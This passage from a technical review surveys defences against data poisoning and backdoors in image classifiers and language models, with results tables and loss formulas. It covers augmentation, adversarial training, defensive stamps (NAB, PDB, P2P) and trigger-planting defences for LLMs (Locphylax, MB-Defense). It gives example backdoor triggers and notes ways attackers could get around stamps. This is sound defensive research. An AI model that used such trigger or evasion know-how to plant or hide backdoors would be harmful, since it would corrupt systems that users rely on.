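| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

The claim in the paper's title holds for the milder techniques, which barely reduced accuracy, but attacks against them still succeeded at least 45% of the time. The two techniques that cut the ordinary attack's success rate to 5% lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6.0 points. Yang and colleagues measured a loss of about 4.5 points for synthetic poison, so strong augmentation isn't clearly better at preserving accuracy, although it is much simpler to run.

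Four-image mixup is also easier to get around. When the attacker knew about it, the attack's success rate rose from 5% to 55%. When Geiping and colleagues let the attacker prepare for their own defence in the same way, gradient matching succeeded in none of 20 trials. The comparison with MaxUp is less clear, because the difference between four successes in 20 and none in 20 could be due to chance. Chance could also explain the apparent improvement of CutMix under the stronger attack.

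MaxUp is the closest of these techniques to adversarial training because it searches for a harmful change, though only among four candidates. Borgnia and colleagues think it implicitly applies an input-gradient penalty like the one Granziol studied.

### Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Standard adversarial training also protects against targeted poisoning. Geiping and colleagues compared it with their own method, training on synthetic poison, against Bullseye Polytope, a feature collision attack that surrounds the target with poison in feature space. The victim retrained only the last layer of a network. The attack succeeded in every trial without a defence, in 5% of trials with adversarial training and in 10% with synthetic poison. With 20 trials, that is no real difference between the defences. Both took roughly 40 minutes, compared with 8 for undefended training.

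Training on synthetic poison preserved far more accuracy than adversarial training, for similar protection. The undefended network reached 92.0% accuracy. Synthetic poison at a mixing ratio of 0.75 reduced this to 88.6%, while adversarial training reduced it to 77.8% with ε = 8 and to 59.0% with ε = 16.

For backdoors, adversarial training can be worse than no defence. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small sticker in the corner of training images from one class and kept the correct labels. This attack is weak against an ordinary network, which can recognise the class without the trigger. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with ε = 8 raised the attack's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9%. The rate also rose from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet.

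The effect persisted when Weng and colleagues made the attack harder to notice. With a one-pixel trigger, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. At a poison rate of 1% instead of 5%, it rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. The effect also appeared with a different defence against adversarial examples, which provides a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations.

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features the network uses. An ordinary network classifies partly by faint patterns that predict the class well but can be erased by a small perturbation. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network relies on stronger features, and a sticker that always appears with one class is a very strong feature. Turner and colleagues perturbed their poisoned images to similar effect, so adversarial training may make the attack easier.

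The effect of adversarial training may depend on how much a trigger changes the pixel values, rather than on how noticeable it is to a person. This would explain why one of their triggers looks like an exception. It removes the blue channel from a small region, which a person hardly notices, yet adversarial training raised its success on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Setting a blue value to zero can change it by up to 255 levels, far more than the 8 that the training covered.

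The reviewer who wrote the paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-review favoured a narrower claim than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness. In the reviewer's view, adversarially trained models use different features from ordinary ones and therefore pick up triggers that consistently appear with one class. The experiments support the narrower claim more directly, since every attack in the main comparison was clean-label.

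The same dependence on strong features can help a defender repair the network after training. One method reconstructs the likely trigger from the trained network, then fine-tunes the network on images that carry this trigger with random labels. After this repair, attacks using a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 39.3% of the time against an ordinary network and 1.2% of the time against an adversarially trained one. But the ordinary network was trained on dirty-label poison and the other on clean-label poison, so the difference may not come from adversarial training alone.

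### The type of perturbation decides

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the test with several kinds of adversarial training. Pixel-bounded training, which Weng and colleagues used, changes the value of each pixel by at most ε. Spatial training moves the pixels slightly without changing their values, searching for the distortion that raises the loss most. Gao and colleagues tried both on two triggers in CIFAR-10. One was a checkerboard patch of 3 by 3 pixels, with correct labels and a poison rate of 0.5%. The other was a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image, with wrong labels and a poison rate of 5%.

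| Trigger | Training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 100% | 94.8% |
| Patch | Pixel-bounded, ε = 12 | 100% | About 80% |
| Patch | Pixel-bounded, ε = 16 | About 0% | About 70% |
| Patch | Spatial | 3.0% | 84.2% |
| Patch | Random distortion | 45.0% | 83.7% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Blended picture | Pixel-bounded, ε = 4 | 4.6% | 87.2% |
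| Blended picture | Random noise | 56.9% | 86.9% |

Pixel-bounded training made the patch backdoor stronger up to ε = 12, as Weng and colleagues had found, and stopped it only at ε = 16, where the network misclassified almost a third of ordinary images. Spatial training stopped the patch with a much smaller loss of accuracy, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the distortion breaking up the patch's shape. It failed against the blended picture, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. A picture blended across the whole image survives small distortions, but it changes each pixel only slightly, and pixel-bounded training covers such changes.

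The rows with random changes show how much the search contributes. At similar clean accuracy, the patch had a success rate of 45.0% with random distortion, against 3.0% with distortions chosen to raise the loss. Stronger random distortion reduced the success rate to 9.9%, but lowered accuracy to 80.5%. Random changes give some protection, as the augmentation experiments also suggest, but they reduce accuracy more for the same level of protection.

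Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of perturbation, with ε = 2 for the pixel values. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, including dirty-label patches, the combination reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, and every rate fell below 6%. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell to 5.5%, but accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time.

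Some other combinations worked about as well, provided they included spatial changes. Combining pixel-bounded training with perceptual training, which limits how much an image may change as measured by a neural network, stopped the blended picture but not the patches. So even the combined method depends on the defender including the right kind of change.

Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which optimises the poison against an adversarially trained network. It succeeded up to 48.7% of the time against ordinary training and less than 3% of the time against pixel-bounded training with ε = 8. This is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who knew of that defence could use a visible patch, which reached a 99.9% success rate at the same ε in Weng and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues did not test the combined method against an adaptive attack.

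### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a theoretical account of when a backdoor is possible at all. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, where real data always has $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1$ between −1 and 1, and the true class is the sign of $x_1$. The defender trains a classifier of the form

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x_1+c\,x_2).$$

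On real data, every value of $c$ gives the same answers, so $c$ is spare capacity. An attacker can add samples with $x_2 = 1$, all labelled positive, and training will then set $c$ to some value greater than 1 without changing clean accuracy. With $c = 2$, the input $(-0.8, 0)$ is still negative, but with the trigger it becomes $(-0.8, 1)$ and scores $-0.8+2 = 1.2$, which is positive.

Manoj and Blum generalise this to memorisation capacity, the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying real data correctly. They prove that a dirty-label backdoor exists if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, and that none meets their definition of success if it is zero. For linear classifiers on $d$ input numbers, with real data that varies in only $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d-s$. The number of poisoned samples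 that suffices depends on the type of model and the success rate the attacker wants, but doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so a larger training set doesn't by itself protect a model.

In this picture, training on altered inputs stops the attacker from using the spare capacity. If the defender adds correctly labelled copies of the real data with $x_2$ shifted up and down, only values of $c$ close to zero fit them. No classifier of this form can then fit both the defender's samples and the attacker's. Manoj and Blum use this conflict to detect poisoning. They prove that, with enough data, a defender who minimises the loss under every possible trigger will either obtain a model that resists the backdoor or see a loss so high that the training set must be corrupted. The proof assumes that the defender knows the set of possible triggers and can carry out the minimisation exactly.

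They tried an approximate version on MNIST. The trigger was a faint X in the corner that changed pixel values by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the pixel-bounded adversarial training used the same limit. With wrong labels on 5–30% of the training set and the digit 0 as the attacker's target, the backdoor always worked after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training.

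The training error was also a clear sign of poisoning. It was 2% without poison and rose to 7%, 17% and 33% at poison rates of 5%, 15% and 30%. The increase nearly matches the poison rate, which suggests that the network assigned most poisoned images to their true class rather than the class on their label. A clean-label attack should not produce this sign, because its poisoned images are labelled correctly and classifying them correctly adds no training error.

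Weng and colleagues used the same limit of 0.3 on the same digits and found that adversarial training helped the attacker. The two attacks differ in their labels, but their triggers probably matter too. The faint X lay within the range of changes the defender trained against, while a sticker that overwrites pixels can lie far outside it. Gao and colleagues' blended picture and checkerboard patch follow the same pattern.

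### Using the backdoor to imitate its own trigger

A defender who already has a poisoned model may not need to guess the trigger. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, computed adversarial examples for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without aiming at any particular wrong class. The errors were spread almost evenly over the classes in a clean network, but most fell into the attacker's target class in a backdoored one. In the backdoored network, the features of the adversarial examples also resembled those of images with the real trigger. The backdoor seems to make it easy to alter an image so that the network assigns it to the target class.

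Fine-tuning on these adversarial examples with their correct labels therefore works much like fine-tuning on triggered images with many different labels. This breaks the link between the trigger and the target class, even though the defender has never seen the trigger.

In *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP*, Kuang, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images to match pictures with text. They poisoned it by fine-tuning it on 500,000 captioned images, 0.3% of which carried a trigger and a caption naming the attacker's target. To repair it, they trained a generator to produce adversarial changes that bring an image's features close to those of triggered images. They then took 250,000 clean image-caption pairs, altered the images in this way, slightly reworded the captions, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The table compares this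 with fine-tuning on unaltered pairs and with CleanCLIP, an existing defence based on ordinary augmentation. BadCLIP is an attack designed specifically for CLIP.

| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | Adversarial images and reworded captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 96.5% | 66.4% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| Blended trigger | 50.3% | 53.3% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| BadCLIP | 99.0% | 74.9% | 89.6% | 36.0% |
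| Average clean accuracy | 58.6% | 53.4% | 55.1% | 53.4% |

Ordinary augmentation removed most of the effect of the two simple triggers but very little of BadCLIP's. The adversarial images worked better against all three, but BadCLIP still succeeded more than a third of the time. Kuang and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 1.73 points, measured against CleanCLIP. Compared with the undefended model, the loss is about 5 points. Plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy just as much, so the loss appears to come from fine-tuning rather than the adversarial changes.

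The generator's training also uses the features of a clean CLIP model, but a defender who has such a model could often use it directly and discard the poisoned one. Without those features, and with unaltered captions, adversarial images still reduced the success rates to 18.4%, 30.5% and 48.3%, which kept most of the benefit against the BadNets patch and a good part of it against BadCLIP.

### Replacing the images altogether

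The opposite approach is to remove the attacker's changes from the data before training the final model. Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, did this with a public diffusion model, which generates images by gradually turning noise into a picture. They used it to generate a variation of every training image with the same content. A small trigger contributes little to the content, so it usually disappears.

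Wrong labels remain a problem, because an image of a dog with a trigger and the label "cat" becomes a clean image of a dog still labelled "cat". Struppek and colleagues therefore train two networks. The teacher learns from the original data and may acquire the backdoor. The student trains only on the generated variations and learns half from the given labels and half from the teacher's predictions. The variations usually don't contain the trigger, so the teacher's backdoor stays inactive and the teacher predicts the true class.

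On 100 classes of ImageNet with 1% dirty-label poison, the method reduced the success rate of a checkerboard patch from 99.9% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.3% to 71.5%. For a blended noise pattern, the success rate fell from 91.1% to 4.0%, but for the Hello Kitty trigger it rose from 80.0% to 84.3%. Struppek and colleagues found patches of pink and flowers in the generated images, which may have served as new triggers. On an easier set of ten classes, the Hello Kitty trigger's success rate fell from 85.4% to 18.8%. Small patches in striking colours, such as blue and red, also survived in some cases.

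Struppek and colleagues expect the method to work even better on less visible triggers, because the diffusion model is less likely to reproduce them. They tested only visible triggers on images with wrong labels, so the experiments don't establish this for clean-label poison. The defender needs no additional images but must trust the diffusion model and the very large dataset it was trained on. Someone who tampers with the generator can poison the training data it produces, and researchers had already planted backdoors in diffusion models when the paper appeared.

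## Can a harmless trigger planted by the defender override the attacker's?

A defender can override the attacker's backdoor with a defensive trigger, or stamp. The defender adds the stamp to some training samples and chooses their labels. After training, the defender stamps every input before the model processes it. This does not remove the original backdoor, so the protection lasts only while the defender keeps stamping inputs.

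### Stamping the samples that look poisoned

*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023) introduced this idea with a method called Non-adversarial Backdoor (NAB). The defender uses an existing detection method to pick out the most suspicious 5% of the training set, then guesses the true label of each of those images. The guesses can come from a network trained on a small set of verified images. If a guess differs from the label in the dataset, the defender replaces the label with the guess and stamps a 2-by-2-pixel black square in the upper left corner of the image. The defender then trains the model as usual and stamps every image at test time.

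Suppose an attacker puts a checkerboard patch on pictures of ships and labels them "airplane". The defender adds a black square to the poisoned images it catches and labels them "ship". The ones it misses keep the label "airplane". To fit both groups, the network has to learn that the checkerboard means "airplane" unless the square is present, in which case it has to use the rest of the image. The square isn't tied to any class, so it should have little effect on clean images.

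Liu and colleagues' visualisations are consistent with this account. The stamped square strongly influenced the network's response to images with the attacker's trigger, but only weakly influenced its response to clean ones. In feature space, poisoned images with the stamp mixed with clean images, while those without it stayed apart. Liu and colleagues conclude that the stamp suppresses the attacker's backdoor without removing it.

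The CIFAR-10 experiments covered four dirty-label attacks at a poison rate of 10%, and a clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues that poisoned a quarter of the target class. With a ResNet-18, NAB reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 99.6% to 0.9%, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

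Despite these low rates, the network classified only 73% of triggered images correctly on CIFAR-10, because it had learned its response to the stamp from guessed labels. Liu and colleagues therefore run each test image with and without the stamp and reject it if the two predictions differ. On average, this filter rejected 94% of triggered images and 3.4% of clean ones. For every attack, the system either rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of the triggered images.

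Clean-label poison already has correct labels, so a defender using NAB who guessed every label correctly would find no mismatch with the dataset and would stamp none of the poison. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the defence works against such attacks only when the guesses are wrong. Their guesses were wrong often enough to reduce the clean-label attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.5%, but a defender with a better labelling method might do worse.

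The defender also has to find enough of the poisoned samples. The table gives the success rate of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 by poison rate and by the share of the data that the defender treats as suspicious.

| Poison rate | No defence | 1% treated as suspicious | 5% treated as suspicious | 10% treated as suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
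| 10% | 100% | 62.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 100% | 78.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

NAB doesn't need to find all the poison. Flagging 5% of the data was enough even when the attacker had altered 20% of it. But NAB fails when the stamped samples are few compared with the remaining poison. Flagging too much data can also hurt accuracy. When the defender flagged 10% of the images and only 1% were poisoned, clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.2%, because most of the flagged images were clean and some received wrong labels.

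### Stamping clean samples

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a defender could protect a model without a detector by attacking it themselves and defending it against that known attack. In a small test, this partly weakened two other attacks, but the defender had to know the attacker's target class.

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, removed the need for both a detector and the target class. Their method, Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), instead requires a separate set of clean, correctly labelled images. In the main experiments this set was a tenth the size of the training set, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. The defender stamps all of them and moves each label up by one class:

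$$h(y)=(y+1)\bmod K .$$

The defender numbers the $K$ classes from 0. In CIFAR-10, "frog" is class 6 and "horse" is class 7, so a stamped frog receives the label "horse". A stamped truck, from the last class, receives the label of class 0, "airplane". At test time, the defender stamps the input and moves the network's answer down by one class, which turns "horse" back into "frog".

Shifting the labels of stamped images trains the network to respond to the stamp. If these images kept their true labels, the network could fit them without using the stamp. The shift moves every class to a different class and no two classes to the same one, so the defender can always recover the original label by reversing the shift.

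With the notation of the earlier sections, $D$ for the untrusted training set and $R$ for the reserved clean images, the network minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}\left(F(x,\theta),y\right)+\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(F(x\oplus s,\theta),h(y)\right)+\mathcal{L}\left(F(x\oplus s+\eta,\theta),h(y)\right)\right],$$

where $x\oplus s$ is the stamped image and $\eta$ is a little random noise. The noisy copies strengthen the network's response to the stamp. For the same reason, training uses each stamped image five times in every pass through the data.

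The stamp is also unusually strong. Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 1, but the stamp's pixels have the value 2. An attacker can't store that value in a normal image, so poisoned images can't contain the stamp. The defender can add it because they control the processing between loading an image and passing it to the network.

No training image carries both triggers, so the network isn't trained on which one should determine its output. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the network may become confused when both are present, and they rely on the stamp being stronger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) lists PDB among the defences that assume a stronger defender, one who controls training, has clean data and alters every test input.

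In tests on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poison rate, PDB reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 95.0% to 0.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.4%. The success rate of one of the seven, a clean-label attack that lays a faint wave pattern over the image, fell from 97.1% to 0.1%. On Tiny ImageNet with a vision transformer, a larger and newer type of network, none of six attacks succeeded more than 0.01% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points for the four attacks that hadn't already damaged it. Training on CIFAR-10 with PDB took about twice as long as usual.

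NAB did much worse in the same tests. On CIFAR-10 it stopped six of the seven attacks, but the seventh, BPP, still succeeded 76.9% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, every attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and clean accuracy dropped to 31%. Liu and colleagues had kept the success rates of three attacks close to 1% on the same images with a smaller network. The poor results come from the developers of a competing method and may reflect their settings, but the results show that NAB doesn't transfer easily to a new set-up.

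Wei and colleagues also tested the stamp against stronger attacks. They enlarged the BadNets patch from 4 by 4 to 10 by 10 pixels on 32 by 32 images, and raised the poison rate to 30%. The attack success rate stayed below 1% throughout.

The label shift makes such low rates harder to interpret. Suppose the attacker's trigger overrides the stamp and the network predicts "airplane", the attacker's target. The defender moves this prediction down by one class and reads "truck", which is wrong but isn't the attacker's target. Wei and colleagues measure accuracy after moving the prediction back. If they count successful attacks in the same way, a success rate near zero could mean that the stamp overrode the trigger, or that the trigger overrode the stamp and the shift then changed the prediction. The share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly would distinguish the two.

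There is some evidence that the stamp overrides the trigger. Wei and colleagues measured how much a BadNets trigger changed the activity inside the network and found that the stamp greatly reduced this change, but they show this for only one attack. An attacker who guessed the shift could also aim one class higher than the class they want, so that the defender's correction would produce the attacker's intended class. Making the patch larger doesn't test this strategy.

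### New labels for a language model

Shifting labels requires a fixed list of classes, so PDB doesn't suit a model that writes free text. *P2P* (Poison-to-Poison; Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to language models. In its setting, a user fine-tunes a language model on a dataset from an outside supplier, and an attacker has poisoned part of that dataset. The stamp is a prompt, a short piece of text that the defender adds to the input.

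P2P creates a second set of labels for stamped samples. If the task has $n$ classes, a stamped sample with label $i$ gets label $i+n$. For film reviews labelled 0 for negative and 1 for positive, the new labels are 2 and 3. If the attacker wants positive reviews to be classified as negative, the training data contains the following combinations.

| Review | Label in training |
|---|---|
| Negative, unaltered | 0 |
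| Positive, unaltered | 1 |
| Positive, with the attacker's trigger | 0 |
| Negative, with the stamp | 2 |
| Positive, with the stamp | 3 |

At test time, the defender stamps every review and reads only the new labels, taking 2 as negative and 3 as positive. If a positive review contains the attacker's trigger, the trigger pushes the model towards 0, which the defender ignores. The model has learned from the stamped samples to choose between 2 and 3 by the content of the review, so it should choose 3.

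This is plausible but not certain, because 0 and 2 both mean "negative". If the model has linked the trigger to negative sentiment in general, and not just to the label 0, the trigger will push it towards 2 as well.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, with Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The poison rate was 5% for SynAttack and 2% for the other attacks. The table shows attack success rates. The model answers with numbers in the main version, and with the words "negative", "positive", "bad" and "good" in the last column.

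| Attack | Trigger | No defence | P2P with numbers | P2P with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Rare character strings such as "mn" | 99.8% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| AddSent | A fixed sentence about a 3D movie | 100% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| SynAttack | A particular sentence structure | 94.3% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| ProAttack | A prompt | 100% | 0.3% | 12.2% |
| CbaAttack | Several keys in different parts of the prompt | 100% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
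| MtbaAttack | Several kinds of trigger in one sample | 99.5% | 7.2% | 11.6% |

These figures are easier to interpret than PDB's because the model has only two possible answers. If it doesn't classify a triggered positive review as negative, it must classify it as positive, so a 6.0% attack success rate means that it classified 94.0% of such reviews correctly. Some of the remaining errors would also occur without an attack. In the BadNets test, the defended model misclassified 4.3% of ordinary reviews, close to the 6.0%. In the CbaAttack test, it misclassified only 3.0%, so most of the 13.8% success rate probably comes from the attack.

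The near-zero result for ProAttack depends on the form of the answers. It rose to 12.2% when the model answered with words, while the result for CbaAttack improved slightly. The table is therefore evidence that P2P greatly reduces the success of every attack, but it isn't enough to rank the attacks by how well P2P stops them.

P2P raised clean accuracy on SST-2 by 0.8 to 2.5 points over the undefended models. Part of this gain may come from the added prompt. Zhao and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt, the answer words and the number of stamped samples, but always used the prompt together with the new labels, so their experiments don't show how much each contributes to the protection.

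The results varied more on other classification tasks. On customer reviews, attacks still succeeded up to 17.4% of the time with Qwen-3-8B and 19.7% with LLaMA-3.1-8B. On news articles sorted into four topics, no attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. Some of this difference may come from how success was measured, because a wrong answer among four topics isn't necessarily the one the attacker wanted.

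For tasks that require written answers, the defender stamps the input and adds a fixed prefix to the correct answer. Five attacks designed to make Qwen-3-8B answer "0.1" to mathematical word problems succeeded 91–94% of the time without P2P and at most 0.8% of the time with it. Accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +3.5 points, depending on the attack.

The method also worked on summarization. With Qwen-3, the attack success rate fell from 95.6% to 0.2%, and the overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries stayed about the same. With DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate fell from 91.4% to 1.2%, and the overlap decreased slightly.

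The argument about new labels applies less well to written answers. In classification, the defender can ignore the attacker's label, but a model writing an answer can still give the attacker's answer after a prefix. The stamp must therefore make the model follow what it learned from correctly answered, stamped samples, so it is especially important that those samples contain no poison.

### Where the stamped samples come from

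Zhao and colleagues describe the source of the stamped samples in conflicting ways. In their problem statement, the defender holds reserved samples, generated by a language model or collected online. Their algorithm instead draws the samples from the dataset that the attacker may have poisoned, without first removing any poison.

If the defender chooses which samples to stamp at random, the stamped samples have the same expected poison rate as the whole dataset. Suppose the dataset contains 10,000 film reviews, 200 of them poisoned, and the defender stamps a quarter of the dataset, a share within the range that Zhao and colleagues used. On average, 50 of the 2,500 stamped reviews are poisoned. Each poisoned review is a positive review with the attacker's trigger and the label 0. P2P adds the defender's stamp and changes the label to 2.

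The model would then see 50 reviews with both triggers, all labelled 2 (negative in the new set). Reading only the new labels, as P2P does, would no longer protect the defender, because the attacker's trigger would also predict label 2. NAB also stamps poisoned samples, but it changes their labels first. PDB avoids the problem by stamping images from a separate clean set.

Read literally, the paper's training formula adds the prompt and the new label to every sample in the combined dataset, including all the poisoned samples. This contradicts the statement that P2P modifies only a subset. Zhao and colleagues don't link to code that would settle which procedure they used.

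The results weakly suggest that the reserved samples were clean. Success rates on SST-2 stayed below 10% as the poison rate rose, even though a random draw would have put increasing amounts of poison among the stamped samples. But the rates could also have stayed low because the model failed to learn the attacker's trigger from the relatively few samples that carried both triggers.

If the samples were clean, P2P needs trusted data, as PDB does. A defender with enough trusted data could train on it alone, but Zhao and colleagues found that training only on the stamped subset lowered accuracy on the news articles by 8.5 points, so the untrusted data is still useful. If the samples were drawn at random, P2P needs less from the defender, but the explanation of why it works is incomplete.

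The mathematical argument in the paper doesn't resolve this. It writes the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR}=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that a stamped input with the attacker's trigger produces one of the new labels. The answer means what the attacker wants with probability $p$ if the label is new and $q$ if it is old. Zhao and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ approaches 1 and $p$ approaches 0 after enough training, which makes the attacker's success rate approach 0.

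Training on stamped samples gives a good reason to expect a high $\alpha$. But assuming that $p$ approaches 0 is assuming that the defence works. If $\alpha=1$ and $p=0.06$, the attack succeeds 6% of the time even though the model always uses the new labels. If the stamped samples include poisoned reviews, training could raise $p$ instead of lowering it, because every training review with both triggers would have the label 2.

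### Control over the inputs

NAB, PDB and P2P all require the defender to stamp every input for as long as the model is in use. This is easiest when the defender runs the model as a service. The published version of *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends the method for such services, with the provider building the prompt into the system. Users then don't have to add the stamp or interpret the new labels.

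The attacker's backdoor still works if the model runs without the defender's trigger. This can happen when a user downloads the weights and sends inputs directly to the model, or when a programming error skips the step that adds the trigger. Zhao and colleagues also say that having to add the trigger limits P2P's use in zero-shot settings, where a user gives the model a task without examples.

The defender may also have to keep the stamp secret. PDB uses pixel values that don't occur in ordinary images, so an attacker can't copy its stamp into the training data. NAB's black square is easy to draw, so an attacker who expected it could put both the square and the malicious trigger on poisoned images with the target label. This would teach the network to predict the target label when it sees the trigger, even if the square is present. P2P's prompt is ordinary text, so an attacker who learned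 the wording could put it into poisoned samples too. A defender who wants to release a model that is safe without a stamp has to remove the attacker's backdoor instead, and some methods try to do this by planting a known trigger and then erasing it.

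## Does planting known triggers and then removing them also remove unknown ones?

A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger can plant a known one and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) propose defences of this kind for language models, called Locphylax and MB-Defense respectively. In most of their tests, the attacker's trigger almost stopped working. Unlike with P2P, the defended model needs no stamp on its inputs. The explanations of why these defences work are less well supported than the finding that they do.

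### Planting the known triggers

Locphylax starts with a finished model that may contain a backdoor, such as one downloaded from a public repository. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger or the response it produces, but has some clean training examples, though Lin and colleagues don't state how many.

The defender chooses two triggers and fine-tunes the model to give a fixed reply to both. In the main example, the attacker's trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024", which makes the model start its answers with "Aha". The defender plants the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", each with the reply "What can I say". In the notation of the earlier sections, the loss for this step is

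$$L_{\text{plant}}=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_0}\mathcal{L}(F(x,\theta),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1}\mathcal{L}(F(x,\theta),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_2}\mathcal{L}(F(x,\theta),y),$$

where $D_0$ contains clean inputs with normal answers. $D_1$ and $D_2$ contain inputs with one of the two defensive triggers, and there $y$ is the planted reply.

Locphylax adds a clustering loss that acts on the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of several thousand numbers that a layer computes for a word, and the model uses the last layer's list to choose the next word. Write $h_i$ for the final-layer hidden state of sample $i$, $n_k$ for the number of samples with defensive trigger $k$, and $\mu_k$ for the average of their hidden states. The clustering loss is then

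$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in D_k}\left(\|h_i-\mu_1\|^2+\|h_i-\mu_2\|^2\right).$$

Every triggered sample is pulled towards both averages. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=2V_1+2V_2+2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2,$$

where $V_k$ is the average squared distance of the samples in $D_k$ from their own average. Minimising the loss therefore makes both groups compact and moves them together. The formula contains no term for the attacker's trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

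The full objective is $L_{\text{plant}}+\alpha L_{\text{cluster}}$. The weight $\alpha$ is a power of ten that brings the two losses to the same order of magnitude at the start of training. If the losses start at 2.5 and 340, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the clustering term starts at 3.4.

Lin and colleagues found that after this training, the attacker's trigger also produced "What can I say", an effect they call answer overwriting. They report that it happens without the clustering loss but is incomplete, so they added the loss to cover more cases. They give no results for Locphylax without it, so how much the loss contributes is unknown.

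MB-Defense plants its triggers earlier, before the defender trains a model to follow instructions. The defender replaces part of the training dataset, which an attacker may have poisoned, with examples that contain one of four triggers: "mn", "bb", "pt" or "mt". Each trigger has its own response made of random words, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron" for "bb". Each takes up 1% of the dataset, for a total mixing ratio of 4%.

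MB-Defense then trains the model on the clean examples, the attacker's poison and the defender's poison, using the ordinary language-modelling loss with no clustering term. Kim and Lee did not test it on a model that someone else had already trained.

### Training the model to ignore them

Locphylax removes the planted triggers by fine-tuning on correct answers. With $t$ standing for either defensive trigger and $x\oplus t$ for an input that contains it, the loss is

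$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(x,\theta),y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(x\oplus t,\theta),y)\right].$$

In both terms, $y$ is the normal answer. The first term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, and the second trains it to ignore the defensive triggers.

This could fail if the planted reply only covers up the attacker's response, because training away the reply might then bring the attacker's response back. That did not happen in an example from Lin and colleagues. Given a negative film review containing the attacker's trigger, a poisoned Llama-3 model answered "Aha, negative". After the planting step, it replied "What can I say?", and after the final fine-tuning it answered "Negative".

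MB-Defense also trains the model to give normal answers when a defensive trigger is present, but it penalises the planted response directly. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(x,\theta),y)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)\right].$$

In this formula, $x$ is a clean instruction, $y$ is its normal answer, $x_d$ is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and $y_d$ is the sequence of random words paired with that trigger. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the normal answer has a probability of 0.2 and the random words 0.8, their ratio is 0.25 and the second term adds 0.058 to the loss. If training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the ratio rises to 90 and the term falls almost to zero.

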